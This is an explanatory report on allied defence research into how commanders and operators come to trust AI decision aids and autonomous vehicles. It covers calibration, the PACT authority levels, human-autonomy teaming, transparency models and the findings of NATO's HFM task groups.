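# NATO and Allied Research on Trust Between Commanders and Autonomous or AI Systems

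## What trust in a command system means and who studies it

A command system is the people, procedures and software through which a commander understands a situation, decides and gives orders. For decades the software mostly stored messages and drew maps. Newer decision-support systems filter reports, assess what an opponent may be doing or recommend an action, and leave the decision to a person. Autonomous systems, such as uncrewed aircraft that pick their own routes, carry out part of a task with little or no supervision. Either kind helps only if the people in charge trust it to the right degree. Since the late 1980s, defence laboratories in NATO countries and Australia have studied when military people trust these systems, distrust them or trust them too much.

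Much of that work has been done through three bodies: the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO), where member nations pool defence research; the UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl); and The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), where Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US share defence research.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

In 2004 two American human-factors researchers, John Lee and Katrina See, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still started from that wording. Under this definition, trust is a person's attitude, so it can exist before the person has used the machine. It also requires something to be at stake. A staff officer may admire a route-planning tool in a demonstration,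 but trusts it when a convoy has to take its route and the officer expects the convoy to get through without being sure that it will.

A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves trust for a given task and set of conditions. It can change without any change in how much people trust the system. In June 1995, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew trusted it as much as they had on earlier voyages, when it had worked, and did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground.

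Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it. An air-defence officer with very little trust in an aid that ranks radar contacts by threat might still work down its list if there were forty contacts on the screen and two minutes to deal with them. Lee and See's account allows for this because trust combines with self-confidence to shape an intention, and workload and the demands of the task then affect what the person does.

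Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness in each set of conditions. For example, an image analyst might use software that finds tanks reliably in open desert but poorly in woodland. An analyst who accepts its desert sightings and checks every woodland one has well-calibrated trust. An analyst who trusts the software moderately everywhere is poorly calibrated, even if that level of trust matches the software's average performance.

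In 1997, the American psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two mistakes people make with automation, and researchers still use their terms. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as happened on the *Royal Majesty*. Disuse is relying on it too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Robert Taylor, a human-factors researcher at Dstl, reported Parasuraman's remark that trust lies between reliability and use. A machine has some level of reliability, a person forms an attitude to it, and then the person decides whether to use the machine.

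Trust is worth including as a middle term between reliability and use only if it predicts use better than reliability alone does, which requires that something besides reliability influence it. According to Lee and See, people base their trust on what they know of a system's purpose (what its designers built it to do), its process (how it works) and its performance. The National Academies committee found that reviews since 2004 consistently describe trust as involving feeling as well as analysis, and as depending on the person, the technology and the surroundings. Other users also influence trust, through reputation and even gossip. Many experiments nevertheless don't measure the attitude. They record whether participants accepted a machine's advice and treat that as a measure of trust, which would count the officer with forty contacts as trusting the system.

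### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why calibration matters. A headquarters has an aid that labels aircraft tracks as hostile or harmless. The aid is right 95% of the time in clear conditions and 60% when an opponent is jamming the sensors. The staff, working alone, are right 75% of the time in both conditions, which are equally common.

| What the staff do | Right when clear | Right under jamming | Right overall |
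|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the aid | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Never accept it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accept it only when clear | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Accept it only under jamming | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

A commander who knew only the averages, 77.5 for the aid and 75 for the staff, would tell the staff to accept everything the aid recommends and gain two and a half points. A commander who knew where the errors fall would gain ten. In the last row, a staff that trusts the aid in the wrong places does worse than a staff with no aid.

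The 85 per cent figure also depends on the staff always being able to tell whether an opponent is jamming. Suppose they judge this correctly a fraction *q* of the time in either condition, and accept the aid only when they believe conditions are clear. They are then right 75 + 20*q* per cent of the time in clear conditions and 60 + 15*q* per cent under jamming, for an average of 67.5 + 17.5*q*. The average is 85 when *q* is 1, but when *q* is under about 0.57 it falls below the 77.5 per cent they would get by always accepting the aid. A staff with a poor sense of when the aid fails would therefore do better to always accept it. This is one reason why researchers care so much about transparency, the information a system gives about its aims, reasoning and uncertainty.

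The mix of conditions matters as much, and in war the opponent chooses it. In a trial with jamming one day in ten, blanket acceptance of the aid's output scores 91.5%. In a war with jamming four days in five, it scores 67%, well below the unaided staff.

Calibration can also make no difference. If jamming hurts the staff as well, so that they are right 90% of the time when clear and 55% under jamming, the aid beats them in both conditions, and knowing which condition holds changes no decision. Erin Chiou and John Lee argued in 2021, in a passage the National Academies committee quoted, that calibration does not matter when the strengths and weaknesses of person and machine are highly correlated, which may help explain why experiments on whether calibration improves joint performance have given conflicting results. They added a case that the table cannot show, in which it may be sensible to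 rely on an aid that is worse than the people it assists because doing so frees them for something more important.

### Why a commander's case is harder

The operator of an uncrewed vehicle usually works with one kind of machine on a task with a visible outcome. The operator can often see the vehicle take a wrong turn and adjust their trust in it, but a commander can seldom see a system's errors so directly.

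AI decision aids can filter information before it reaches the commander. ANTICIPE, a prototype, automatically extracts and processes critical information from land, sea, air and the other domains of operations. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *2024 NATO STO Highlights* calls it the first AI decision aid to go through an exercise of NATO's collective-defence commitment. Its testers looked at trust, workload and situational awareness, though the *Highlights* gives no figures. Commanders can question what such a tool shows them, but they will find it much harder to question what it left out, because nothing on the screen marks the omission. The National Academies committee warned of the reverse problem, in which people may distrust an AI system that performs well simply because it acts on more information than they can see and its advice conflicts with their narrower view.

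Commanders often do not use the system themselves. A staff officer runs it, another summarises the result, and the commander hears a briefing. Researchers call people in this position passive users, and have found that trust in a technology affects them as well as the people who operate it. The commander is then partly trusting the staff and their judgement of the tool. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, argue in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, a paper for a NATO meeting, that military AI is more an "opaque assemblage of technologies" than a single actor. They add that everyone from commanders to logisticians may have to rethink what trusting it means.

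The worked example supplied the figures of 95% and 60%, but a real staff has to learn them from feedback, which in command comes late or never. Suppose an aid predicts an attack in the north, the commander moves the reserve there, and no attack comes. The aid may have been wrong, or the move may have deterred the opponent. Without evidence of performance, the commander has to rely on purpose, process and reputation, and process is often opaque in systems that learn from data. Exercises provide some feedback, but under scripted conditions, and an AI system may perform worse when the real situation differs from the one its developers trained it for. The effect of a rare failure on trust is also hard to predict. In studies of highly reliable automation that eventually failed, people's trust afterwards split into two clusters, and individual differences such as a general disposition to trust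 did not explain the split well.

Finally, the commander answers for the result. The table counted every error alike, but a commander cannot, because shooting down an airliner and missing a bomber have very different consequences. The commander also decides how much freedom to give the machine. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a UK policy review, borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues between how well a system can manage by itself and how far it may direct itself. Giving a modestly competent system a lot of freedom leads to over-trust, while giving a highly competent one little freedom leads to under-reliance and wastes its capability. A person remains responsible in both cases, which is why the later policy debate turned to meaningful human control, a requirement that people understand, influence and answer for what an AI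 system does.

Krause also judged that trust in such systems was underdeveloped within the armed forces, and that there was little research on the subject and so limited evidence. Most of the existing research has come from government laboratories, and the way they work together has shaped what they could find out.

### The laboratories and the bodies that join them

Dstl is the UK Ministry of Defence's science organisation. The government created it in 2001, when it part-privatised the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, so earlier British work appears under that agency's name or those of its predecessors. Dstl employs about 4,800 people, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, according to its *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* (2026). Human factors is a small part of its work, which ranges from nerve agents to lasers. The ministry plans to combine Dstl with another part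 of the department, Defence Science and Technology, to form a new Defence Research and Evaluation organisation, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Defence* page. Dstl's counterparts in Canada and Australia are Defence Research and Development Canada and the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG).

TTCP links these laboratories with those of the US and New Zealand. It began with a memorandum that President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan signed on 25 October 1957, as Garamone recounts in *Program encourages scientific collaborations*. Members exchange research under a memorandum of understanding. The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 3100.08* (2012), the instruction on American participation, gives the programme's purpose as acquainting the countries with one another's programmes, avoiding duplication and identifying technologies on which they might collaborate.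 DSTG's *The Technical Cooperation Program* describes it as Australia's most important link to the partners' defence laboratories. The British now tend to speak of "Five Eyes science and technology", after the intelligence alliance of the same five nations, and Dstl's *Five Eyes science and technology* puts the number of scientists involved at over 2,000.

The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) is larger and more formal. It descends from an aerospace research group that NATO set up in 1952, was called the Research and Technology Organisation until 2012, and reports to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body. Its *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) lists nearly 400 activities involving roughly 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. Seven committees ran them in 2024, and an eighth began work in 2025. The Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel is the most relevant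 here. Its mission statement, reproduced in CSTS's *NATO Panel Meetings*, a page of a US military medical centre, covers health, protection, and the "psychological and cognitive compatibility" of people with their equipment and missions. The last of these includes trust in machines and human-autonomy teaming, which is the design of teams in which people and automated agents share goals and tasks. The panel numbers its activities, so HFM-247 is one group. Other panels also study trust in machines, and ANTICIPE came from the Information Systems Technology panel.

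Any nation, NATO body or scientist in the network can propose a task group, but at least four nations must support it. The panel must then unanimously endorse a written proposal, usually at one of its two meetings a year. The proposal is approved unless the Science and Technology Board, on which senior national defence science officials sit, objects within two weeks. If the idea is still immature, a small exploratory team first checks whether it justifies a larger effort. Once approved, the group has at most three years. Its members are national experts whose own countries pay for their time and experiments, while NATO's support office in Paris manages the network. This arrangement is cheap and gives each country access to work it did not fund. But a group can do only what its members' governments choose to pay for, and the arrangement favours comparing studies that each laboratory already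 had under way over building one large common experiment.

Task groups usually produce a technical report, sometimes with a demonstration or field trial, while symposia and workshops produce volumes of proceedings. None of this work is binding. The unanimous votes decide only whether to begin it, and the procedure has no later step at which governments accept the findings as rules. The STO's mission is to generate knowledge and give advice. NATO makes commitments separately, through standardization agreements, which each nation decides whether to ratify. If a task group recommends, for instance, that every decision aid display a confidence level for its advice, the recommendation will reach a headquarters only if a ministry, an armed service or one of NATO's standardization bodies adopts it.

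## From the electronic crew member to supervising uncrewed vehicles, 1988–2012

Research on military trust in machines began largely in the cockpit. By the mid-1980s the pilot of a single-seat fast jet had to fly low while watching several sensors, managing weapons and avoiding missiles. Designers began to discuss software that could do some of a second crew member's work, which they called the electronic crew member. The US started a programme to build one, the Pilot's Associate, in 1985.

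In April 1987 American air force researchers described the idea of an electronic crew member to engineers in London and ergonomists in Swansea. Both audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether a pilot and a piece of software could be called a team, and why anyone would still need a pilot. Their questions led American, British and German researchers to hold a workshop on human-electronic crews in 1988, and three more followed in 1990, 1994 and 1997.

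Each meeting had a question for a title. The first was about whether the human and the electronic crew member could work together. *The Human-Electronic Crew: Is the Team Maturing?* (Emerson, Reinecke and colleagues, 1992) contains the 1990 papers, and *The Human-Electronic Crew: Can We Trust the Team?* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) contains 27 papers from 1994. Robert Taylor, then at the Defence Research Agency, a forerunner of Dstl, and John Reising of the US Air Force edited the 1995 volume. They asked how much confidence "higher authorities" should have in decisions that a pilot and a machine reach together, a question that concerns commanders as well as pilots.

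### The aids in the cockpit

The Pilot's Associate was meant to assess the situation, propose plans and infer what the pilot intended, so that it could offer help without being asked. Some of its results passed to a US Army helicopter programme. European countries built their own aids for different aircraft.

The French Copilote Electronique was a pilot aid for combat aircraft. Five companies shared the work. Dassault Aviation handled the interface and the modelling of the pilot, while others handled aircraft systems, mission planning, and air and ground threats. A French aerospace medicine institute interviewed Mirage F1 reconnaissance pilots to learn how they reasoned. The designers wanted the aid to take its own limits into account and to follow the pilot's logic closely enough not to cause surprises. They also found that knowledge from interviews alone was not reliable enough to put into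 software, and planned to correct it in a simulator.

In Germany, Reiner Onken's group developed CASSY, a cockpit assistant for civil aircraft, and CAMA, a military version for transport aircraft with two pilots. CAMA's designers ruled out autonomous decisions, and the aid could not act on the weapons system without the pilot's order. Britain's Mission Management Aid handled the flow of information in future attack aircraft. The later Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year Ministry of Defence programme at Farnborough that finished around 2001, added sensors that monitored the pilot's state. These programmes had mixed success, and researchers at the workshops were already arguing about why.

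Aircrew at the 1994 meeting did not object to an electronic crew member, provided that it never surprised them and they stayed in charge. One discussion group complained that the field had made little progress since 1990 and was repeating earlier work. It recommended starting with a modest aid that monitored the aircraft's health, partly because a complete electronic crew member was unaffordable and the idea of one made pilots anxious. Another group argued that crews mainly needed better information, which might not require an electronic crew member. The meeting's list of 43 questions included whether it was placing too much emphasis on trust.

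### What the workshops measured

The earliest evidence came from the judgements of aircrew. For the 1988 workshop, British researchers collected tactical decisions from crews of the two-seat Tornado and had them rated for factors connected with trust. The demand for trust rose with the risk and the likelihood of bad consequences, while actual trust was low when a decision required much judgement and involved much doubt. A dangerous and ambiguous decision therefore called for a lot of trust but received little. A related comparison found that RAF aircrew rated trust lower in the single-seat Harrier, where the pilot's only partner was a computer, than in the Tornado, which carried a second person. The aircraft also differed in other ways, so the missing navigator may not explain the whole gap.

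A 1990 model added the operator's self-confidence, workload and skill to the influences on whether people use automation. Later experiments supported part of the model by showing that people tend to hand a task to automation when they trust it, and take the task back when they distrust the automation and feel confident enough in themselves.

In the study closest to a command system, Annette Simpson and George Brander of the Defence Research Agency examined a prototype that combined data from a ship's sensors into a single picture of surrounding vessels and aircraft. The prototype displayed its best hypothesis about what each contact was and whether it was hostile. Operators used it in trials at sea in June 1992 and February 1993, and the researchers compared what operators said in questionnaires and interviews with video and software logs.

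| Operators who said that they | After the 1992 trial | After the 1993 trial |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the system | 50% | 40% |
| did not trust it | 25% | 20% |
| were unsure whether they trusted it | 25% | 40% |
| knew how accurate it was | 50% | 90% |

By the second trial nearly all the operators thought they knew how accurate the system was, yet fewer of them trusted it. Simpson and Brander attributed this to doubts about its predictability. After the 1993 trial, 80% of operators were unsure whether the system was predictable, and the other 20% said it was not always predictable. They had learned how often it was wrong but not when it would be wrong, so their trust was not calibrated.

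The groups were probably small. The paper does not give their sizes, but the first trial's results are multiples of 25% and most of the second's are multiples of 10%, which would fit groups as small as four and ten. The people and their training also changed between trials, so the fall in trust from 50% to 40% could mean very little. The mismatch between what operators said and did is more informative. After the second trial, 90% said they asked the system for explanations often or very often, but the logs and videos showed that they rarely did. During the recorded periods, nobody opened the window that showed how uncertain a hypothesis was. One reason may be that the designers had written the explanations mainly for developers.

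The operators did overrule the system. The logs recorded 818 attempts to change whether a contact counted as friendly or hostile and 648 to change its type. Often they had information the software lacked, such as a visual sighting or a voice report, though most could give no better reason than a gut feeling. After the second trial, 40 per cent said they would never accept a hypothesis if they disagreed with its reasoning. A headquarters staff that judges advice by whether the reasoning resembles its own will reject some correct advice and gain least from an aid that reasons differently from people.

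Taylor's own experiment at the 1994 meeting tested what happens when an aid changes how much it helps. Twelve staff members from the research centre, none of them aircrew, did three tasks at once on a computer: they kept a cursor on target, corrected drifting gauges and balanced fuel between tanks. In two five-minute scenarios, the software took on more of the work as the tasks became busier. In the other two, it began the same way, then warned that it was about to take over a task completely but instead handed it back as demand peaked.

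Only three of the twelve participants noticed the failures. Performance showed no clear pattern linked to the failures, and ratings of trust stayed near the middle of the seven-point scale throughout. The others had absorbed the extra work without realising that the machine had stopped helping. With twelve people and short runs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. But it shows that trust can become badly calibrated even when people are not credulous. If people cannot tell a harder situation from a less helpful machine, they cannot learn from the machine's failures. They may also blame themselves, as Taylor and his co-authors suspected.

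Taylor and Reising also printed a keynote by Group Captain G. A. Miller, who sponsored human-factors research at the Ministry of Defence. As a Tornado squadron commander, he had let crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar because the pilot could monitor the radar and override it. He trusted the crew and the radar together, and would not have trusted the electronics alone. He also doubted that better machines would be given much more freedom. Commanders who distrusted sensors might make pilots identify a target by eye before firing, but such rules were also the politicians' last means of controlling events on a battlefield, and politicians would still want that control if sensors were trustworthy.

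### PACT and authority agreed in advance

Engineers had tried to solve the workload problem with adaptive aiding, in which the software helps more when the pilot is busy and less when things are quiet. The First Law of Adaptive Aiding held that a computer may take tasks from a person but may not give them back, which keeps it from dropping work on an overloaded pilot. This rule conflicts with evidence that people monitor automation poorly if they never do the task themselves, and that short spells of manual control help them catch failures. With or without this rule, an aid that steps in automatically can seem unpredictable, and Taylor's participants could not tell when it had stepped back.

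Taylor's group at Farnborough answered with PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), developed for the Cognitive Cockpit. For each task, a contract between the pilot and the computer sets what the computer may do without the pilot's authorisation. PACT has six levels, while earlier scales of automation had as many as ten. The names of the levels come partly from military terms for support between units. The table shows how one task, releasing flares to decoy a heat-seeking missile, is handled at each level.

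| Level | What the computer may do | When a missile approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing | The pilot sees the threat, chooses flares and releases them |
| At call | Advise if asked | The pilot asks for advice, and the computer recommends flares |
| Advisory | Advise unasked | The computer recommends flares at once, and the pilot releases them |
| In support | Advise, then act if authorised | The computer recommends flares and releases them when the pilot agrees |
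| Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | The computer announces the release and goes ahead unless the pilot stops it |
| Automatic | Act on its own | The computer releases flares, and the pilot can only interrupt |

Pilots set the levels task by task, usually while planning the mission. A pilot might leave the fuel system on automatic, put flares on direct support and keep weapons no higher than in support. The pilot can change a level in flight or agree beforehand that an event will change it, for instance that flares will move to automatic if a missile comes within a certain distance.

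Agreeing in advance on what the machine may do was meant to make trust less necessary in the moment. Suppose a missile is six seconds away and flares need two seconds to work. At the in-support level, the pilot has four seconds to read the advice, decide whether to believe it and reply. Under a contract for direct support or automatic release, the pilot has already made that judgement on the ground, with time to consider how reliable the missile warning is and the consequences of wasting a flare. The judgement becomes a rule, and in the air the pilot has only to remember what it allows the machine to do.

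A contract is only as good as the pilot's judgement when setting it. It specifies what the machine may do but not how well it will do it, so pilots who knew only the average accuracy of their warning system, as the naval operators did, would set a poor contract however careful they were. The contract also has to cover conditions that nobody foresaw during planning. Under direct support, silence counts as consent, though a pilot may be silent because of overload, disorientation or a blackout.

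The Cognitive Cockpit's monitoring of the pilot addressed the last of these problems. If sensors indicated that a pilot had blacked out under high acceleration, the aircraft could take a recovery action that the pilot had authorised before take-off, without anyone overriding the pilot's authority. A false alarm, however, would take control from a pilot who was well, and Farnborough researchers acknowledged in 2002 that monitoring was not yet reliable enough.

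### From the cockpit to the control station

Miller's trust in the terrain-following radar had depended on a crew in the aircraft with, in the words of the keynote, "a highly developed survival instinct". An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to notice a wrong turn or be killed by it. Its operator, at a control station, sees only what the sensors and the radio link deliver, sometimes late. These vehicles were attractive, however, because one person might direct several of them and so multiply a force. By the early 2000s, having one person direct several vehicles had become a problem for NATO's human-factors researchers.

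The HFM panel set up a task group on uninhabited military vehicles, HFM-078/TG-017, which worked from 2002 to 2005. It started from the view that no military vehicle is truly uninhabited, because an operator is always involved. Many of the problems on its agenda had already arisen in the cockpit, including flexible levels of automation, interfaces that adapt to the operator and ways of assessing the operator's state. The ratio of operators to vehicles was a new problem, and it ties the system's value to trust in a way that can be quantified.

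If each vehicle needs one minute of attention and can then be left alone for five, one operator can look after six vehicles in turn. In general, if a vehicle needs *a* minutes of attention and can be left for *n*, the operator can manage (*a* + *n*) / *a* vehicles, ignoring switching time. An operator who distrusts the vehicles and returns to each after two minutes can manage only three. If jamming cuts the time a vehicle can safely be left to two minutes, but the operator keeps managing all six, each vehicle is left unchecked for three minutes too long in every cycle. The operator's over-trust then affects all six vehicles, whereas a pilot who over-trusts one aid makes one error at a time.

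The next task group, HFM-170, ran from 2007 to 2012 and dealt entirely with supervisory control of several vehicles. A supervisor gives machines goals, watches how they carry them out and intervenes when necessary, so the work is largely deciding which machine to leave alone. PACT's contracts suit this work because an operator with six vehicles cannot approve each action as it arises but can decide beforehand which actions need approval. The British policy-management software in the five-nation trial of 2018 descends from PACT.

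## The NATO teaming group and the Southsea symposium, 2014–2018

After HFM-170, the HFM panel set up another task group, HFM-247, which argued for replacing supervisory control with human-autonomy teaming. Its 20 scientists came from seven nations and drew on ten national research activities.

Supervision becomes harder as the number of machines grows, because each one adds goals to set and behaviour to watch. More capable software does not remove this difficulty if every decision still has to go through one person. A machine partner that knows the aim of the whole mission could, for example, notice that nobody is covering the northern approach, offer to cover it, and give warning when it can't.

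The group attached a condition that it called "user sovereignty", meaning that the person has final authority over what the team does. The two ideas conflict, because a machine that waits for approval each time is still a supervised tool, while one that uses its initiative will sometimes act before the user has agreed. PACT's designers had met the same problem in the cockpit and dealt with it by setting the machine's authority before take-off.

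One argument for teaming was that it would help people place the right amount of trust in automation. NASA researchers working on airliners with smaller crews gave the group a technical update, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, which describes automation that communicates in terms of goals and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations and actions. People can then adjust their trust appropriately and focus their supervision on the functions that need it.

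### Design patterns and working agreements

Seven nations with ten projects needed a common way to describe their machines. They borrowed the design pattern, which architects and programmers use to describe a reusable solution to a recurring problem. The patterns for human-autonomy teaming start from the software's relationship to the person.

In delegation, the software carries out a task the person gives it. For example, a pilot tells an uncrewed aircraft to search a valley, and the software on board picks the route. In an associate system, the software works beside the person towards the same mission goal, monitors the work and offers help or warnings without waiting for an order. Germany's CASSY and CAMA were systems of this kind. A hybrid combines the two. An operator might direct six uncrewed aircraft, each with its own delegate on board, while an associate in the control station alerts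 the operator that nobody has looked at the fourth aircraft for ten minutes.

Each pattern calls for trust in something different. The person who delegates has to judge whether the software can do the task, and can often see from the result whether it did. An associate also assesses its user's workload or attention, so the user has to decide whether that assessment is sound. In the hybrid, the operator may come to rely on the associate to flag which aircraft needs attention. If it fails to flag one, the operator may miss the problem too, even if their trust in each aircraft is well calibrated.

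A pattern only describes a relationship. In architecture, people trust patterns because builders have used them many times and found that they work. Autonomous military teammates had almost no such record in the mid-2010s, so the patterns helped researchers compare designs but gave them little reason to prefer one.

American members of this research community went further and treated the agreement between the partners as a separate design pattern, judging by the title of a 2017 paper by Gutzwiller, Espinosa and colleagues, *A Design Pattern for Working Agreements in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. A working agreement sets out who does what, under which conditions, and which actions need approval. In the defence of an air base, for example, the software might be allowed to reroute a patrol vehicle inside the fence, but need approval to send it outside and have to leave any contact near a public road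 to the operator.

This resembles a PACT contract and has the same appeal. It also helps people who never operate the system, such as commanders, who can read an agreement and object to a line in it but cannot inspect an operator's feelings about the system.

However, the agreement has to stay short enough to read. Ten tasks need ten entries, or forty if each entry can differ between clear and jammed conditions and between peacetime and hostilities. An operator preparing for a mission will probably leave most of the forty at their defaults. The operator is then trusting whoever wrote the defaults, perhaps an engineer who did not have this mission in mind.

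### Three levels of transparency

An agreement does not show the operator how the machine is doing at a given moment. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) set out a US Army Research Laboratory model for providing that information. The model adapts a well-known account of situation awareness by the American engineer Mica Endsley, in which a person first notices what is around them, then understands it, then anticipates what will happen next. A transparent agent supplies information for each step.

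Suppose that software recommends sending patrol boat A, rather than boat B, to inspect a vessel approaching a harbour.

| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and trying to achieve | Boat A is on its way to the vessel and will arrive in nine minutes |
| 2 | Why | Boat B is closer, but the channel is too shallow for it at low tide |
| 3 | What the agent expects, and how sure it is | Boat A will probably get there before the vessel enters the harbour, if the vessel keeps its present speed |

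Level 2 lets the operator check the software's reasons against facts the software lacks. An operator who knows that the tide gauge broke yesterday can reject the recommendation, but would have no grounds to do so from level 1 alone. Level 3 bears most directly on calibration because it can show the operator that this recommendation is weaker than the last.

In a 2016 experiment, Army researchers Joseph Mercado, Jessie Chen and colleagues tested the idea by having volunteers direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles from a simulated control station. For every mission, an agent offered two plans and marked one as its first choice, which was not always the better plan. The display showed level 1 information only, levels 1 and 2, or all three. As the display became more transparent, the volunteers made better decisions, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, with no increase in workload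 or response time. The laboratory's main message to NATO was that transparency improved decisions.

The researchers counted correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, which matters more than the rise in trust. If six of ten recommendations are good, a display that merely makes people more agreeable could lead them to accept all ten, including the four bad ones. Better calibration should raise both counts.

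The finding that transparency added no time or workload is harder to apply to a real control station, where someone has to read the extra information. If reading the agent's reasons adds half a minute to every visit, the operator who could look after six vehicles can manage only four. But the distrustful operator, who could manage only three, could manage four if the explanations justified leaving each one alone for the full five minutes. Transparency is therefore worth the extra reading time when it corrects a serious misjudgement, but it burdens an operator whose trust was already about right.

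A review by Australia's DST Group therefore looked at response time and workload as well as performance, and compared the Army's model with one that the US Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons published in 2013. Lyons's model includes the information the machine has about the person. An operator may need to see that the software has assessed them as overloaded, because that could explain why it has suddenly stopped asking for approval. Showing this assessment adds still more to the display.

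Level 3 has a further weakness: it depends on the agent estimating its own reliability accurately. Software trained to classify aircraft in clear conditions may keep reporting high confidence after an opponent starts jamming and the software's accuracy drops. In that situation, the extra information leaves trust more poorly calibrated than a blank screen would.

### Moving the explanation out of the mission

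Chris Miller, an American human-factors researcher who had worked on the Army helicopter aid that followed the Pilot's Associate, raised a more basic objection. Designers add automation mostly because people have too much to do, so the software often acts when its user has least time to read about its reasons. Operators in the British naval trial of 1993 rarely looked at the explanations on offer, which is consistent with his argument.

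Miller proposed "displaced transparency", which moves the explanation to another time or place. During planning, the operator and the software can go through what the software will do if a vehicle loses its radio link or a second threat appears. After the mission, a debriefing can show why the software abandoned a contact the operator thought important. The explanation can also go to somebody else. An analyst with ten free minutes could examine the reasoning behind a recommendation while the commander sees only the recommendation and the analyst's opinion of it.

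The operator still needs some information during the mission, but it can be very brief. The helicopter aid that Miller worked on displayed its estimate of what the crew and the aid itself were doing in four short lines of text, which the crew could correct by pressing a button. A crew that has rehearsed the possibilities on the ground needs little more than the name of the one that has occurred.

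Preparing before a mission may well take more total attention than reading explanations during it. If software makes twelve recommendations in a mission and each explanation takes half a minute to read, the operator loses six minutes, while preparing for four contingencies at five minutes each takes twenty. The extra time is worthwhile because operators have more time to spare in a briefing room than under attack. The National Academies committee reached a compatible view in 2022, that explanations may directly affect decisions when people have enough time to review and process them.

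Miller supported the proposal with earlier findings that planning before a mission and debriefing after it are beneficial. Those findings make the proposal plausible, but they do not show that explaining software before or after a mission is as useful as explaining it during one. Researchers who took up the idea after 2021 observed that most work on transparency still focused on the period during the task.

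Displacement also has limits. A briefing can describe the conditions in which an aid usually fails, but someone still has to recognise those conditions during the mission, so a briefing cannot replace a warning that jamming has begun. Debriefings prepare people for the next mission on the assumption that the software will be the same. The committee expected people to have difficulty keeping an accurate picture of a system that learns and changes, perhaps with limited time for training. If developers update a system every week, last week's debriefing may be misleading.

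These difficulties led HFM-247 to recommend further research on continuous trust calibration, one of six areas it identified. Calibration has to be continuous because trust and trustworthiness can both change during a mission, often for unrelated reasons.

Designers could approach this in two ways. They could have the system report its reliability as conditions change, which is level 3 transparency and has the same problem that the system may misjudge its own reliability. Or they could have the system estimate how much its user trusts it and respond, for instance by asking for a second look when an operator accepts a doubtful label within a second. Asking people to rate their trust every few minutes would be a nuisance, so the estimate would probably come from their behaviour. But overloaded officers also accept labels quickly, even when they have little trust in the aid. Software that mistook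 their speed for trust would interrupt them when they were already overloaded.

### The symposium and its evaluator

In October 2018 the HFM panel held HFM-300, a symposium on human-autonomy teaming, in Southsea, England. Dstl presented a survey of trust and measures of teamwork. At the time, the five TTCP nations were about to test Allied IMPACT, their shared control station for uncrewed vehicles.

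Robert Taylor wrote the technical evaluation and, having co-edited the 1995 workshop volume, could tell what had changed in a quarter of a century.

Taylor assessed whether each of the 24 contributions addressed the effects of teaming. Nine reported measured effects, five did not consider effects, and the other ten fell in between. Taylor concluded that the symposium had offered more rhetoric than proof.

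The contributions also received ratings for human readiness on a scale from 1 to 9. The scale is modelled on the one for technological maturity, but it measures how far developers have shown that a design suits its users. None of the contributions got beyond level 5, so by this measure none was ready for use in a headquarters or a squadron. In the wording that American human-factors specialists later adopted as a standard, level 5 means that developers have evaluated prototypes in simulations of part of a mission. Level 6 requires a mature design and a demonstration in a realistic simulator or in the field.

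The session on legal and institutional questions got the lowest ratings. These may reflect the raters' backgrounds as much as the session's quality. The raters came from HFM-247, whose members were mainly human factors specialists, and a lawyer's paper on responsibility has no prototype to test in a simulator. The low ratings are weak evidence that the legal work was poor, but they suggest that little of it had reached a form designers could use.

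The raters were members of HFM-247 who had spent years arguing for teaming and had reason to favor research that supported it. Even so, they placed no contribution above level 5, and outsiders would probably not have scored the work higher. The scores are less useful for ranking the contributions against each other, because the raters may have been judging their own or their colleagues' work.

### Does the structure of the team matter?

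One experiment presented at Southsea tested the group's central claim. US Air Force researchers asked whether a person and a partner work better as a team than as supervisor and subordinate, and whether it matters if the partner is a machine.

Twenty-four participants defended a simulated air base from a control station that let one operator manage several uncrewed vehicles. Each worked with a partner in four 30-minute trials. Two trials were "operator-driven", a form of supervisory control in which the operator directed the partner's work, and two were "role-driven", in which each partner had separate responsibilities. One trial under each structure was more complex than the other. Some participants had a human partner. The others had what appeared to be an autonomous agent but was played by a person, a method known as a Wizard of Oz experiment.

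When each partner had a role, teams did better on every performance measure and had a lower workload. The kind of partner made no difference to performance, but teams of two people communicated more, and participants rated a human partner higher for trust and reliability than the supposed machine.

Fixed roles might help by sparing the operator the work of assigning tasks. In a hypothetical thirty-minute period, an operator and a partner split forty one-minute tasks equally, so each has twenty minutes of work. If the operator also spends fifteen seconds assigning each of the partner's tasks, the operator is busy for twenty-five minutes and has little time left for surprises. Fixed roles remove that overhead, but they help only if the work arrives in the expected proportions. If thirty of the forty tasks fall within one partner's role, that partner has no slack while the other is idle for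 twenty minutes. HFM-247 was interested in collaboration that can be adjusted during a mission as a way to address this problem, but the experiment compared two fixed structures.

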